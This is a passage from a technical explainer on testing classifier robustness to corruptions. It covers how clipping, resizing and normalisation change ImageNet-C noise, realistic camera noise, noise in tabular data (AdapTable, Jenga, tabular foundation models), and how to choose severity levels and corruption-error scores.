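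$$\tilde y = y\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{y}{s}\right)-(y-1)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{y-1}{s}\right)+s\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{y}{s}\right)-s\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{y-1}{s}\right)$$

Here φ is the density of a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and Φ is the probability that such a variable falls below the given value. For a black pixel the result is about 0.4s. This raises black regions by about 8 on the 0–255 scale at level 1, which is hard to see, and by about 39 at level 5. White regions fall by the same amount, so at level 5 the difference between black and white shrinks by 30%, and the noise test is partly a test of reduced contrast. The effect is greatest for images with large black areas, such as X-rays or handwritten digits on a black background.

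Clipping also weakens the noise. At level 5, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise falls from 0.38 to about 0.32 in a mid-grey region and 0.22 in a black one. Uniform noise keeps a standard deviation of about 0.35 in mid-grey, so the two types no longer match. Up to level 3, they remain well matched in mid-grey regions.

### Resizing and normalisation

Shrinking an image after adding noise weakens the noise. If the resizing program averages k pixels with independent noise of standard deviation s, the noise in the result has standard deviation s/√k. Reducing a 500-by-375 photograph to a short side of 256 pixels merges about 2.1 pixels into each new one. Ignoring clipping, this reduces noise of 0.38 to 0.26, or from level 5 to level 4. Reducing a 4,000-by-3,000 phone photograph to the same short side merges about 137 pixels into each new one, and the same noise falls to 0.03, well below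 level 1. These figures assume true averaging, but some resizing methods use only a few neighbouring pixels, however large the reduction, and leave more of the noise.

Averaging pixels to shrink an image doesn't undo the brightness shift from clipping. If clipping has raised the average of a black region to 39, that average stays the same at any size. A large photograph with strong added noise can therefore reach the classifier nearly noiseless but with faded contrast.

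If a tester adds noise to a 32-pixel image and then enlarges it to 224 pixels, each speck becomes a blotch about seven pixels wide. A tester who wants to reproduce ImageNet-C should add noise at the classifier's input size, but one who wants to imitate a noisy sensor would do better to add it at full resolution and then resize the image as usual.

Testers should add noise before normalisation, the step that puts pixel values on the scale the classifier saw in training. A common method for ImageNet subtracts each channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. Noise of 0.38 added after this step equals only 0.086 in pixel units, about level 1. A tester who makes this mistake could report that a classifier is robust to level 5 noise after testing it only at about level 1. Clipping to 0 and 1 after normalisation would also be wrong, because normalised values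 extend well outside that range. Cohen and Gilmore clip and round first, then normalise as they did in training.

### How camera noise differs

Shot noise, or photon noise, follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the noise grows with brightness, but more slowly than the signal does. A pixel that receives an average of 100 photons has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the signal, while one that receives an average of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. Read noise does not depend on brightness.

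The standard Poisson–Gaussian model combines the two. If y is the noise-free brightness of a pixel and z the recorded one, then

$$\operatorname{var}(z\mid y)=a\,y+b$$

where a sets the strength of the photon noise and b is the variance of the added sensor noise. (This a has nothing to do with the width of uniform noise.) The simple Gaussian test is the case where a is zero and b is s².

Azzari and colleagues tested the model on 30 photographs of one still scene, taken with a phone sensor at ISO 1250, a fairly high sensitivity setting. From the raw pixel values, recorded before any processing, they estimated a as 0.0043 and b as 0.000058. The measured variance was 0.0002 at a brightness of 0.025, where the model predicts 0.00017, and 0.0029 at a brightness of 0.7, where it predicts 0.0031. At 0.95 the measured variance dropped to 0.0024, while the model predicts 0.0042, because the sensor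 also clips values.

These values make ImageNet-C's noise look strong. At mid-brightness, the phone's raw noise has a standard deviation of 0.047, well below the 0.08 of level 1. The comparison is only rough, because raw values are proportional to light, whereas finished photographs use a tone curve that stretches the shadows. Applying the standard sRGB curve reduces the phone's noise from 0.047 to about 0.03 at a raw brightness of 0.5, and raises it from 0.017 to about 0.04 at a raw brightness of 0.05. Darker areas of the finished photograph therefore end up noisier than brighter ones, at least before the camera removes any noise. A darker scene or a higher ISO setting would also make the noise stronger.

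ImageNet-C's shot noise does depend on brightness. The code in yamle multiplies each pixel value y by a constant c, draws a Poisson count with that mean and divides by c, which gives a variance of y/c. For full-size images, c falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5, where a white pixel represents an average of three photons. But the code adds the noise to finished pixel values, so bright areas become the noisiest, whereas in the phone example dark areas are the noisiest after the tone curve.

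Camera processing also links the noise in neighbouring pixels. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the camera estimates the missing colours from nearby pixels. This step, called demosaicing, spreads an error in one measurement to its neighbours. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?*, found that this makes the noise harder to remove. A standard noise-removal method left strong noise behind when they gave it the sensor's true noise level, and worked much better when they gave it 1.5 times that level. Removing noise before demosaicing lost fine detail, so real low-light photographs may be missing texture as well as being noisy.

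*A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) reports that noise in neighbouring pixels had little correlation in raw data but was correlated in finished images, though pixels further apart were almost independent. Processing also increases the correlation of noise between colour channels. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) isolated the noise at an extreme setting, ISO 409,600, by subtracting an average of 20 photographs of the same scene. The correlation between colour channels was about 0.002 in raw data, 0.09 in PNG files and 0.5 in JPEGs.

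The simple test therefore omits the link between noise and brightness, the correlation between pixels and channels, and the detail lost in noise removal. It also omits some sensor defects, such as row noise, which appears as horizontal stripes and is included in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*. Where raw files are available, it is more realistic to add independent noise with variance ay + b to the raw values and then run the camera's normal processing. Only tests on real noisy photographs can show whether the extra realism changes the conclusions about a classifier.

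### Noise and fine texture

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while fur and fabric contain many high ones. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies, much as JPEG does within each block.

Independent noise is equally strong at every frequency, which is why engineers call it white. In the derivation by Azzari and colleagues, each Fourier coefficient of the noise is a sum over all pixels, with each pixel's noise multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1. This multiplication leaves the variance of each pixel's noise, s², unchanged, and the variances of independent values add. Every coefficient in an N₁ by N₂ pixel image therefore has variance N₁N₂s². The derivation doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, so uniform noise with the same variance has the same spectrum before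 clipping.

Most of a photograph's strength is in the low frequencies, while the added noise is equally strong on average at all frequencies, so it harms fine patterns much more than coarse ones. In JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks, level 1 noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 20 to each of the 64 coefficients. This error barely affects a broad gradient with a coefficient of 300 but hides a faint texture with a coefficient of 5.

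How much this matters depends on which frequencies the classifier uses. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed that fine detail alone can be enough for classification. They trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images with the coarse patterns removed, and accuracy stayed above 50% even though people could barely see what remained.

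They then added one wave pattern at a time to the ImageNet validation images and recorded the errors at each frequency. The patterns typically changed each pixel by no more than about 0.07 on the 0–1 scale, yet some reduced accuracy to below 30%. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A second ResNet-50, trained on images with Gaussian noise, was much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest.

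Yin and colleagues also tested five versions of ResNet-50 on corruptions that they generated in memory, avoiding the compression in the published ImageNet-C files. Two versions filtered every input, one keeping only coarse patterns and the other removing only the very coarsest. Another used AutoAugment, a varied mix of image changes in training, from which the researchers had removed changes to brightness and contrast. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels for each corruption:

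| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise in training | 74.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| Only coarse patterns kept | 70.8 | 49.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
| Coarsest patterns removed | 75.0 | 39.8 | 64.6 | 49.1 |
| AutoAugment | 77.3 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 56.6 |

Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The first four rows fit the frequency account well. The versions that did better than ordinary training on noise did worse on fog and contrast, and the version that did worse on noise did better on both. AutoAugment did better on all three, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

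Loss of fine texture can explain only part of the damage, though. The filter that kept coarse patterns retained a square of 45 by 45 frequencies out of 224 by 224, or about 4%, so it removed about 96% of the noise's power and reduced its standard deviation to a fifth. Noise still lowered this version's accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with 31 for ordinary training. White noise also disturbs the coarser patterns, so a classifier that has to rely on them still loses accuracy.

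The frequency account also fails in at least one case. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average spectrum as fog and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on it. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a classifier can learn to classify images without using high frequencies, which carry little of an image's strength, but not without using low ones.

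The main risk for a tester is that a good score on white noise may not carry over to coarser noise. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to keep only a narrow band of frequencies and rescaled it to a fixed strength. On the coarsest noise, the classifier with ordinary training made fewer than half as many errors as the one trained on white noise. That noise was much coarser than anything demosaicing produces. Demosaicing mainly correlates the noise in adjacent pixels, and shrinking a large photograph removes most of that correlation. The problem is more likely with classifiers that work on full-resolution crops or enlarged images. For these, the tester can blur the noise slightly, rescale it to the original standard deviation and run the test again.

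## Adding noise to tabular data

A single noise strength suits every pixel in an image because all pixels use the same scale, but the columns of a table have no common scale. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) notes that the meaning of a value depends heavily on its column. An error of 5 is trivial in an annual income, noticeable in an age and enormous in a number of children. Some columns hold categories, which have no size, and others have limits or must add up to a total.

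### The procedure

The tester first standardises each numerical column by subtracting its average in the training set and dividing by its standard deviation there. The tester then draws a separate random value for each cell and adds it. In the column's original units, this is

$$x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+\sigma_j\,n_{ij}$$

where x is the value in row i and column j, σ is the column's standard deviation in the training set, and n is noise with standard deviation s. An s of 0.1 therefore means noise one-tenth as large as the column's normal spread. This table shows the effect on some invented loan data:

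| Column | Training standard deviation | Noise at s = 0.1 | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 12 years | 1.2 years | An 18-year-old becomes 16 |
| Annual income | $40,000 | $4,000 | A low income becomes negative |
| Number of children | 1.1 | 0.11 | One child becomes 1.08 |
| Share of credit limit used | 30 points | 3 points | 99% becomes 103% |
| Total debt | $90,000 | $9,000 | The total no longer matches the separate debts |
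| Type of employment | none | none | A category has no number to change |

The averages and standard deviations should come from the training set, because noise increases the spread of the test set. With s = 1, standardising the noisy test data by its own standard deviation would shrink every value by about 30%, so the classifier would face a change of scale as well as noise. Some models scale their own inputs. According to *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN v2 normalises its inputs and applies a power transform, which makes skewed columns more symmetrical. For such models, it is simplest to add the noise in original units and let the model scale the result.

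The standard deviation is a poor basis for setting the amount of noise in very skewed columns. A few huge incomes can raise it so much that ordinary incomes receive far more noise than the tester intended. Noise of $4,000 is also 40% of a $10,000 income but 2% of a $200,000 one. Adding noise to the logarithm of income gives all incomes a similar percentage error and never produces a negative income.

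Categorical values need a different kind of corruption. A tester can replace a share of the values with a different category, or redraw them at random from the training column, which sometimes returns the original category. Suppose 90% of applicants are employees and 10% are self-employed. Replacing 20% of the values reduces the share of employees to 74%. On average, redrawing 20% changes only 3.6% of the values and keeps the share of employees at 90%. Testers should therefore report which method they used, because "20% corrupted" could mean either.

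Finally, the tester decides whether to repair impossible values. Clipping can return a percentage to the range from 0 to 100, and a total can be recalculated from its noisy parts. Rounding is less useful for counts. In the example, the number of children would change after rounding only if the noise exceeded 0.5, which would happen in fewer than one cell in 100,000. Adding or subtracting 1 in a small share of rows makes more sense.

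Whether to include impossible values, such as negative incomes, depends on how the classifier receives its data. If an application form rejects negative incomes, the test should not include them. If nothing checks the data, impossible values are a realistic part of the test, but the test then measures the classifier's response to unfamiliar values as well as to noise.

### The AdapTable corruptions

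*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines six changes to tables of test data and uses them to test its method for adjusting a trained classifier's predictions to new data. The results also include the unadjusted classifier, a small neural network.

The three datasets come from TableShift, a benchmark of natural shifts in tabular data. HELOC covers repayment of home-equity loans, Voting covers turnout in US presidential elections, and Childhood Lead covers high blood lead levels in children. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the results over the classes. The best possible score is 100.

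| Change to the test data | Definition | HELOC | Voting | Childhood Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original test rows | 38.2 | 77.3 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.1, in units of the column's training standard deviation | 33.1 | 76.6 | 47.9 |
| Uniform noise | Between −0.1 and 0.1, in the same units | 33.0 | 76.5 | 47.9 |
| Random drop | Each cell has a 20% chance of replacement by a random training value from its column | 31.4 | 72.5 | 47.9 |
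| Column drop | Each column has a 20% chance of such replacement in every row | 32.3 | 72.8 | 47.9 |
| Numerical shift | Rows with unusual values in the most important numerical column appear more often | 33.8 | 76.3 | 48.1 |
| Categorical shift | Rows with rare values in the most important categorical column appear more often | 32.3 | 85.2 | 48.8 |

The noise results are less informative than they look. On Childhood Lead, the network's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two classes) was exactly 50%. It was evidently giving every child the same label, and noise can't make that any worse. A macro F1 of 47.9 from such a classifier implies that about 92% of the children belonged to one class, so its plain accuracy would have been a misleadingly high 92%.

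The network was also weak on HELOC, with a balanced accuracy of 53.2% before any corruption. Its F1 fell by about 5 points under noise, but the standard error of the original score was 3.5 points. The standard errors under noise were 0.0, which suggests that the two sets of scores may come from different training runs. The only clear measurement is on Voting, where Gaussian noise lowered the score by 0.7 points and uniform noise by 0.8.

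With both noise parameters set to 0.1, the uniform noise has one-third of the Gaussian noise's variance. The uniform noise still did at least as much damage on Voting, which probably just means that both effects were small.

The two drop corruptions, which Kim and colleagues describe as missing values, actually replace cells with values from other rows, so the classifier's input has no gaps. These corruptions are much stronger than the Gaussian noise. Replacing a number with an independent draw from the same distribution produces an average squared change of twice the variance. With 20% of cells replaced, the average over all cells is 0.4 times the variance, compared with 0.01 times for the noise. This fits the larger loss of almost 5 points on Voting.

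The effect of column drop depends heavily on which columns are chosen. Childhood Lead has only seven columns, so about one run in five would change nothing. Kim and colleagues averaged three runs, which is too few for a table that small.

The last two changes draw existing test rows with unequal probabilities. They don't alter the rows, so they aren't corruptions in the sense used here. For the numerical shift, the probability is inversely proportional to the density of a Gaussian fitted to the training column. A row three standard deviations from the average is about 90 times as likely to be drawn as a row at the average, so a few extreme rows can dominate the test. Redrawing rows can also change the class proportions or make the test set easier, which may be why the Voting score rose to 85.2 under the categorical shift.

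The adjustment method raised the HELOC score from 33.1 to 57.6 with Gaussian noise and from 38.2 to 64.5 without it. Because the gains are similar, they are not evidence that the method repairs noise. The method corrects for changed class proportions, which were already present in these test sets.

### Jenga and related tools

Adding small errors to every cell is a reasonable way to model imprecise measurement, but many errors in tables come from faulty software. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes an engineer who replaced missing ages with zero. The model had learned from real ages, so it treated the people whose ages were missing as toddlers.

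Their Python library, Jenga, applies errors to a chosen column and a chosen fraction of the rows:

- Missing values remove entries.
- Swapped values move entries between two columns, as when someone fills in the wrong box on a form.
- Scaling errors multiply values by 10, 100 or 1,000, as when software records milliseconds instead of seconds.
- Gaussian noise imitates measurement errors.
- Encoding errors replace characters in text, such as "a" with "á".

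Jenga can choose the affected rows completely at random, based on another column, or based on the value itself. For example, incomes might be missing completely at random, more often for young people, or more often when they are high. Only the first method is like ordinary added noise, which doesn't depend on the table's contents.

Schelter and colleagues draw the standard deviation of the noise from between 2 and 5 but do not give a unit. If the unit is the column's standard deviation, the noise is 20 to 50 times as strong as in AdapTable. If it is the column's original unit, the noise would overwhelm the values in a column that counts children but hardly affect those in an income column. Anyone using the library should check how much the noise changes the data before interpreting a score.

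Jenga makes several corrupted copies of the test set and scores the model on each. In one example, Schelter and colleagues removed values from four categorical columns in the data for a model that predicts high incomes. Removing work class had almost no effect, while removing marital status had the largest. A single score for a corrupted table can hide such differences, so corrupting one column at a time is useful as well. Jenga can also record whether a data check would have caught the errors, which matters if the check would stop the bad rows from reaching the classifier.

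Later tools have extended this approach. *CURED* (2026) draws on the tab_err package, whose numerical errors include outliers, wrong units and added amounts, and whose categorical errors include typos and replaced values. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) applies errors modelled on Jenga's to Adult, an income dataset, at three severity levels. A group of classifiers then labels the corrupted rows to create realistic labelling mistakes. This differs from a corruption test, which keeps the original labels.

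However, one of their options would be useful in a corruption test: keeping only the rows that every classifier labelled correctly before the corruption. Any later mistake must then come from the corruption. But the remaining rows are easier than average, so the resulting loss would not represent the full test set.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) is closer to adversarial testing. Its tool, SAVAGE, corrupts training data to lower a model's performance, so the results do not show how a trained classifier handles noisy test rows.

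### Loss that no classifier can avoid

A drop in accuracy under noise does not always mean that the classifier is weak. Suppose a table has one feature, X, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 whenever X is above zero. A classifier that sees X can be right every time. If the tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the classifier instead sees Z = X + sU, where U is a standard normal variable independent of X.

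By symmetry, the best rule is still to predict 1 when Z is above zero. This rule fails when the noise moves a value across zero. To find how often that happens, plot X on the horizontal axis and U on the vertical. The points form a round cloud with no preferred direction, so the probability of any wedge from the centre is its angle divided by 2π. The errors on positive values of X lie between the downward vertical axis and the line X + sU = 0, a wedge with angle arctan(s). An equal wedge on the other side contains the errors on negative values. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

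$$\frac{2\arctan(s)}{2\pi}=\frac{\arctan(s)}{\pi}$$

The lowest error rate any model can achieve from Z alone is 3.2% for s = 0.1, 14.8% for s = 0.5 and 25% for s = 1.

For uniform noise on (−0.1, 0.1), the lowest error rate is about 2.0%. When noise is weak, the error rate is roughly the density of X at the threshold, 0.399, times the average size of the noise. That average is 0.05 for the uniform noise and 0.08 for Gaussian noise with s = 0.1. The uniform noise therefore causes 63% as many errors as the Gaussian noise, even though it has a third of the variance.

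The example also qualifies the earlier description by Li and colleagues, in which a corruption changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between input and label. That holds for the original feature X, since X above zero still means label 1. But the classifier receives only the recorded value Z, and noise changes both Z and its relation to the label. Without noise, a recorded value of 0.05 always means label 1. With s = 0.1, it means label 1 only 69% of the time.

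In most cases, some of the loss is avoidable. Suppose the label is 1 when X is above 1, and s is 0.5. A classifier trained on clean data would use a threshold of 1 and misclassify 9.6% of noisy rows. But values of X just below 1 are more common than values just above it, so a noisy reading slightly over 1 more often comes from a true value below 1. The best threshold for noisy data is 1 + s², or 1.25, which reduces the error rate to 8.6%. So 8.6 points of the loss are due to missing information, and one point is due to training on clean data.

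Real tables have no formula for the lowest error rate. A tester can roughly estimate it by training a second classifier on rows with the same noise and testing both classifiers on the same noisy test set, much as Janeiro and colleagues did with compressed images. Only the accuracy that the second classifier fails to recover can be due to missing information. If a table contains both income and tax paid, each can partly make up for noise in the other, so the unavoidable loss will be smaller than in the one-column example.

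### Trees, linear models and neural networks

A linear model multiplies each standardised feature by a weight and adds up the results. Independent noise in every column changes this score by a random amount with standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where w is the weight of column j. With weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 and s = 0.1, the score's noise has a standard deviation of 0.23. If the model predicts 1 for scores above zero, a row with a score of 0.2 changes label 19% of the time, while a row with a score of 1 almost never does.

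A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each row, such as whether income is above $40,000. Adding a little noise to a row doesn't affect its prediction unless the noise changes the result of one of these tests. The row then goes down another branch and may get a very different prediction. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees with different thresholds, so their predictions usually change more gradually.

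Trees can be fragile when many rows have the same value. Suppose a third of applicants have no savings, the smallest positive balance is $10, and a tree puts its threshold at $5. Noise with a standard deviation of $500 pushes almost half of the people without savings over the threshold, and clipping negative balances to zero does not help. A change of a few hundred dollars would barely affect a linear model's prediction. Some very large errors, however, affect trees less than linear models. Multiplying one income by 1,000 sends it to the same branch as any other high income, but in a linear model it can outweigh every other column.

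A neural network's response to small noise depends on how steeply its output changes near each row, which varies with the architecture and training. The outputs of many networks also keep rising or falling outside the range of the training data, so extreme values can affect these networks as they affect linear models.

Models that learn the same boundary lose the same accuracy from the noise. In the one-column example, a linear model, a tree with one split and a neural network could all learn a threshold at zero, and each would then have a 3.2% error rate at s = 0.1.

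Few measured comparisons exist. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network. The three datasets covered credit, contraceptive choice and telephone customers. They trained the classifiers on clean data, corrupted the test features in ten steps and averaged the results of five runs.

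All five types of model declined roughly linearly and at about the same rate. The two linear models lost about 10% of their F1 when the feature quality score fell from 1 to 0.5. The nearest-neighbour classifier hardly changed on one dataset, which Budach and colleagues regard as specific to that dataset. The models differed more when the errors were in the training data instead. On the credit data, a little noise reduced the neural network's F1 by more than 10%, while the other models initially lost little.

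This is weak evidence about small numerical noise because most of the columns were categorical: 13 of 20 in the credit data, 7 of 9 in the contraceptive data and 16 of 19 in the telephone data. In those columns, Budach and colleagues replaced a share of the values with other categories. They also reported numerical and categorical errors together, and note that the results do not show how much each contributed.

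Second, the study multiplied the numerical noise by the column's average instead of its standard deviation. For ages with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, its formula gives noise of about 12.6 years at the mildest step, compared with 1.2 years for AdapTable's. A column with an average near zero would receive almost no noise, however widely its values varied. The study also did not test random forests or boosted trees as classifiers, although these are among the most widely used models for tables. Its results support the claim that no family is immune to corrupted features, but they can't show which family is most robust to small noise.

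### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on a large collection of tables, often synthetic. The user then gives it a table with some labelled rows, and it predicts the labels of the other rows without further training. TabPFN is a prominent example.

Recent papers report that these models are robust to noise, but the noise is often irrelevant columns or wrong labels. Unlike noise in feature values, neither removes information from the test rows, so good results on those two problems are weak evidence of robustness to noisy feature values.

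Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, studied TabPFN on synthetic tables with two useful columns. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With six random columns added, TabPFN scored 0.974. The score stayed high as they increased the total number of columns from 4 to 512. It also stayed high when up to 128 of the 512 columns were distorted versions of the useful ones, although some of the model's attention then went to the distorted columns.

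Hu and Ghelichi also flipped up to 35% of the labels, and ROC-AUC did not fall. They must have flipped only the labels that the model learned from, because if 35% of the test labels had also been wrong, even a perfect model would have scored only about 0.65 with balanced classes. They list tests on stressed versions of real datasets as future work.

*Seldon TFM family* (2026) also adds irrelevant columns, up to 500, but divides each model's accuracy by the best accuracy any classifier could achieve. The best accuracy is 76.7% with or without the extra columns, so any decline comes from the model. The same division would be useful for feature noise. In the one-column example with s = 0.5, the best accuracy is 85.2%, so a classifier that scores 80% has reached 94% of the best possible accuracy.

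*TabICLv2* (2026) replaces up to half of the training labels in six real datasets with random ones. Its model tended to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods. With two equally common classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so at most about 25% of the labels are wrong. Hu and Ghelichi's 35% is therefore a harsher test, though on much simpler data.

*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) comes closer to testing noise in the data itself by varying the random disturbances in the process that generates synthetic tables. It reports that its model keeps a large advantage across many types of noise. But it predicts numbers, not classes, and does not compare clean and noisy copies of the same test rows. It also describes as insufficient the existing tests of how these models respond to disturbances.

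Research on how tabular foundation models work suggests that they may respond differently to feature noise. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFNv2 behaves much like a vote among similar labelled rows. A simple version of that vote reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the full model. TabICLv2 behaves more like a rule that picks the class with the nearest average, and such a rule reached 85.4%, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

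In TabPFNv2, a few labelled rows get most of the weight in the vote. Noise could plausibly change which rows those are, while a class average would stay the same. But both models compare rows in an internal representation, and noise might move a row far in that space, so only a direct test can show which model is more robust.

This test is easy to run because these models need no retraining. The tester can first add noise only to the test rows, then add the same kind of noise to the labelled rows too and compare the scores. If the second score is higher, the model adapted to the noise once it had noisy examples, so some of the original drop in score was avoidable.

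## Choosing severity levels and computing scores

The result of a corruption test depends heavily on the corruption's strength and the score reported. It is best to choose both before running any classifier, because a tester who has seen the results can easily pick the levels and score that favor one model.

### Setting the levels

The easiest option is to copy the levels of a benchmark such as ImageNet-C. The scores can then be compared with published results if the image size, file format and order of steps also match, but they do not predict accuracy in any particular setting. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests systems that find people in aerial search-and-rescue images, states that its levels run from mild to severe but are not fitted to real incidents, and it does not claim that any level corresponds to one.

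The same level number can also mean very different amounts of damage. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested classifiers that score an image on a list of named concepts and then choose a label from those scores. They measured the damage to ImageNet-C images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for images closer to the original. A fall of 6 decibels means that the typical pixel error has doubled. The table shows the results for one classifier, with a clean accuracy of 70%:

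| Severity level | PSNR, Gaussian noise (dB) | Accuracy, noise | PSNR, JPEG (dB) | Accuracy, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 54% | 29.0 | 58% |
| 2 | 21.4 | 45% | 28.0 | 53% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 30% | 27.4 | 49% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 15% | 26.0 | 37% |
| 5 | 13.4 | 5% | 24.7 | 24% |

At level 5, the typical pixel error from noise is almost four times the error from JPEG compression. Matching the corruptions by PSNR doesn't make them equally hard either. JPEG at level 5 and noise at level 1 have nearly the same PSNR, yet accuracy is 24% on the JPEG images and 54% on the noisy ones. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images, is higher for the JPEG images (0.71) than for the noisy ones (0.58), even though accuracy on the JPEG images is lower.

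*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth, therefore uses an SSIM target of 0.2 for noise and 0.7 for the other corruptions. Its developers chose these values so that the corruptions would look about equally strong, and participants in a user study agreed with the choices 87% of the time. This is a reasonable way to match corruptions by eye, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reduce a classifier's accuracy equally.

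To predict accuracy in a particular service, the tester should base the severity levels on that service. For JPEG, the tester can work out the quality factors of recent uploads from their quantisation tables. For camera noise, the tester can photograph a still scene many times and measure how much each pixel varies. For a table column, the tester can compare pairs of independent readings of the same quantity. If each reading has an error with standard deviation s, the difference between two readings has standard deviation s√2, so a standard deviation of 7 in the differences implies one of about 5 in each reading's error.

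The test data already contain some of this error. If the test rows came from a device with an error of 5 and the new device has an error of 13, the tester should add noise with standard deviation √(13² − 5²), or 12.

The results should also be weighted by how often each level occurs. Suppose 80% of uploads have a JPEG quality of 90, 15% have 50 and 5% have 20. With the ResNet-50 accuracies that Ehrlich and colleagues measured, the expected accuracy is 75.0%, which is 0.3 points below the accuracy on the original files. Giving the three qualities equal weight would give an estimated loss of 1.7 points. Even a well-weighted estimate covers only compression, and the service's images may also differ from the test set in lighting or subject.

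The remaining option is to raise the strength until people begin to fail. This supports the claim that the classifier makes mistakes on images that still hold enough evidence for a person. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) built such a scale in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using existing data on people sorting distorted images into 16 categories. They converted each person's accuracy p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The score for a distorted set is the difference between its average logit and the average for undistorted images, divided by the standard deviation for undistorted images.

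People did significantly better than guessing on 54 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The scale's most extreme group consisted of the combinations on which people performed at chance, and Xu and colleagues consider these less useful for comparing people with models. The exact cut-off is uncertain because only four people were tested on each combination.

Li and colleagues found that the best vision models now match or slightly outperform people on the study's distorted images, and typically outperform them when the distortion hides parts of the image or changes its brightness. Severity levels too hard for people can therefore still separate strong models, although a model's errors at those levels may have been unavoidable.

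Whichever method the tester uses, the levels are worth checking to confirm that they differ. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists measured strengths for many corruptions. Level 1 of one Gaussian blur implementation left the images essentially unchanged, and for a camera fault that sets the black level too low, PSNR was slightly higher at level 2 than at level 1. *AegisBench* requires the average of a chosen image statistic to move steadily from level to level, though single images can depart from this trend because the corruptions are random.

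### Why the whole curve is needed

Testing at a single severity level can be misleading. The accuracy of AgroVisNet, the leaf-disease classifier of Mandal and colleagues, fell from 99.57% on clean images to 97.11% at noise level 2, 67.33% at level 3 and 20.16% at level 5. A tester who used only one level would have judged the classifier robust to noise at level 2 but useless at level 5.

The average over the five levels was 63.37%. Given the other figures, accuracy at level 4 must have been roughly 33% to 35%, so accuracy fell by about 30 points between levels 2 and 3 and by a similar amount between 3 and 4. A classifier with 63% accuracy at every level would have the same average, but limiting the noise would not make it reliable, so it would need a different response. For AgroVisNet, the useful next step would be to test more noise strengths between levels 2 and 4.

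The average also depends on the highest severity level included. Without level 5, AgroVisNet's average under noise would be 74.2%, and its average under JPEG compression would rise from 91.85% to 97.9%.

Shen and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by testing across the full visual-change scale from their human study. They drew corruption strengths at random, measured the visual change in each image, fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against that change, and used the area under the curve as the score. By their measure, ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covers only 43.6% of the range and almost none of the milder half. Two networks with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noise had different scores over the full range, and another pair swapped ranks.

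The area under the curve is a fairer summary than an average over five arbitrary levels, but it weights every degree of visual change equally. Few real services receive images spread evenly from perfect to unrecognisable, so the curve is more useful than its area.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a single number for comparing models on ImageNet-C. They divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E is the error rate of model f under corruption c at level s, the corruption error is

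$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Researchers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption and lower is better. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. The relative corruption error compares how much the error rate rises above its clean value:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

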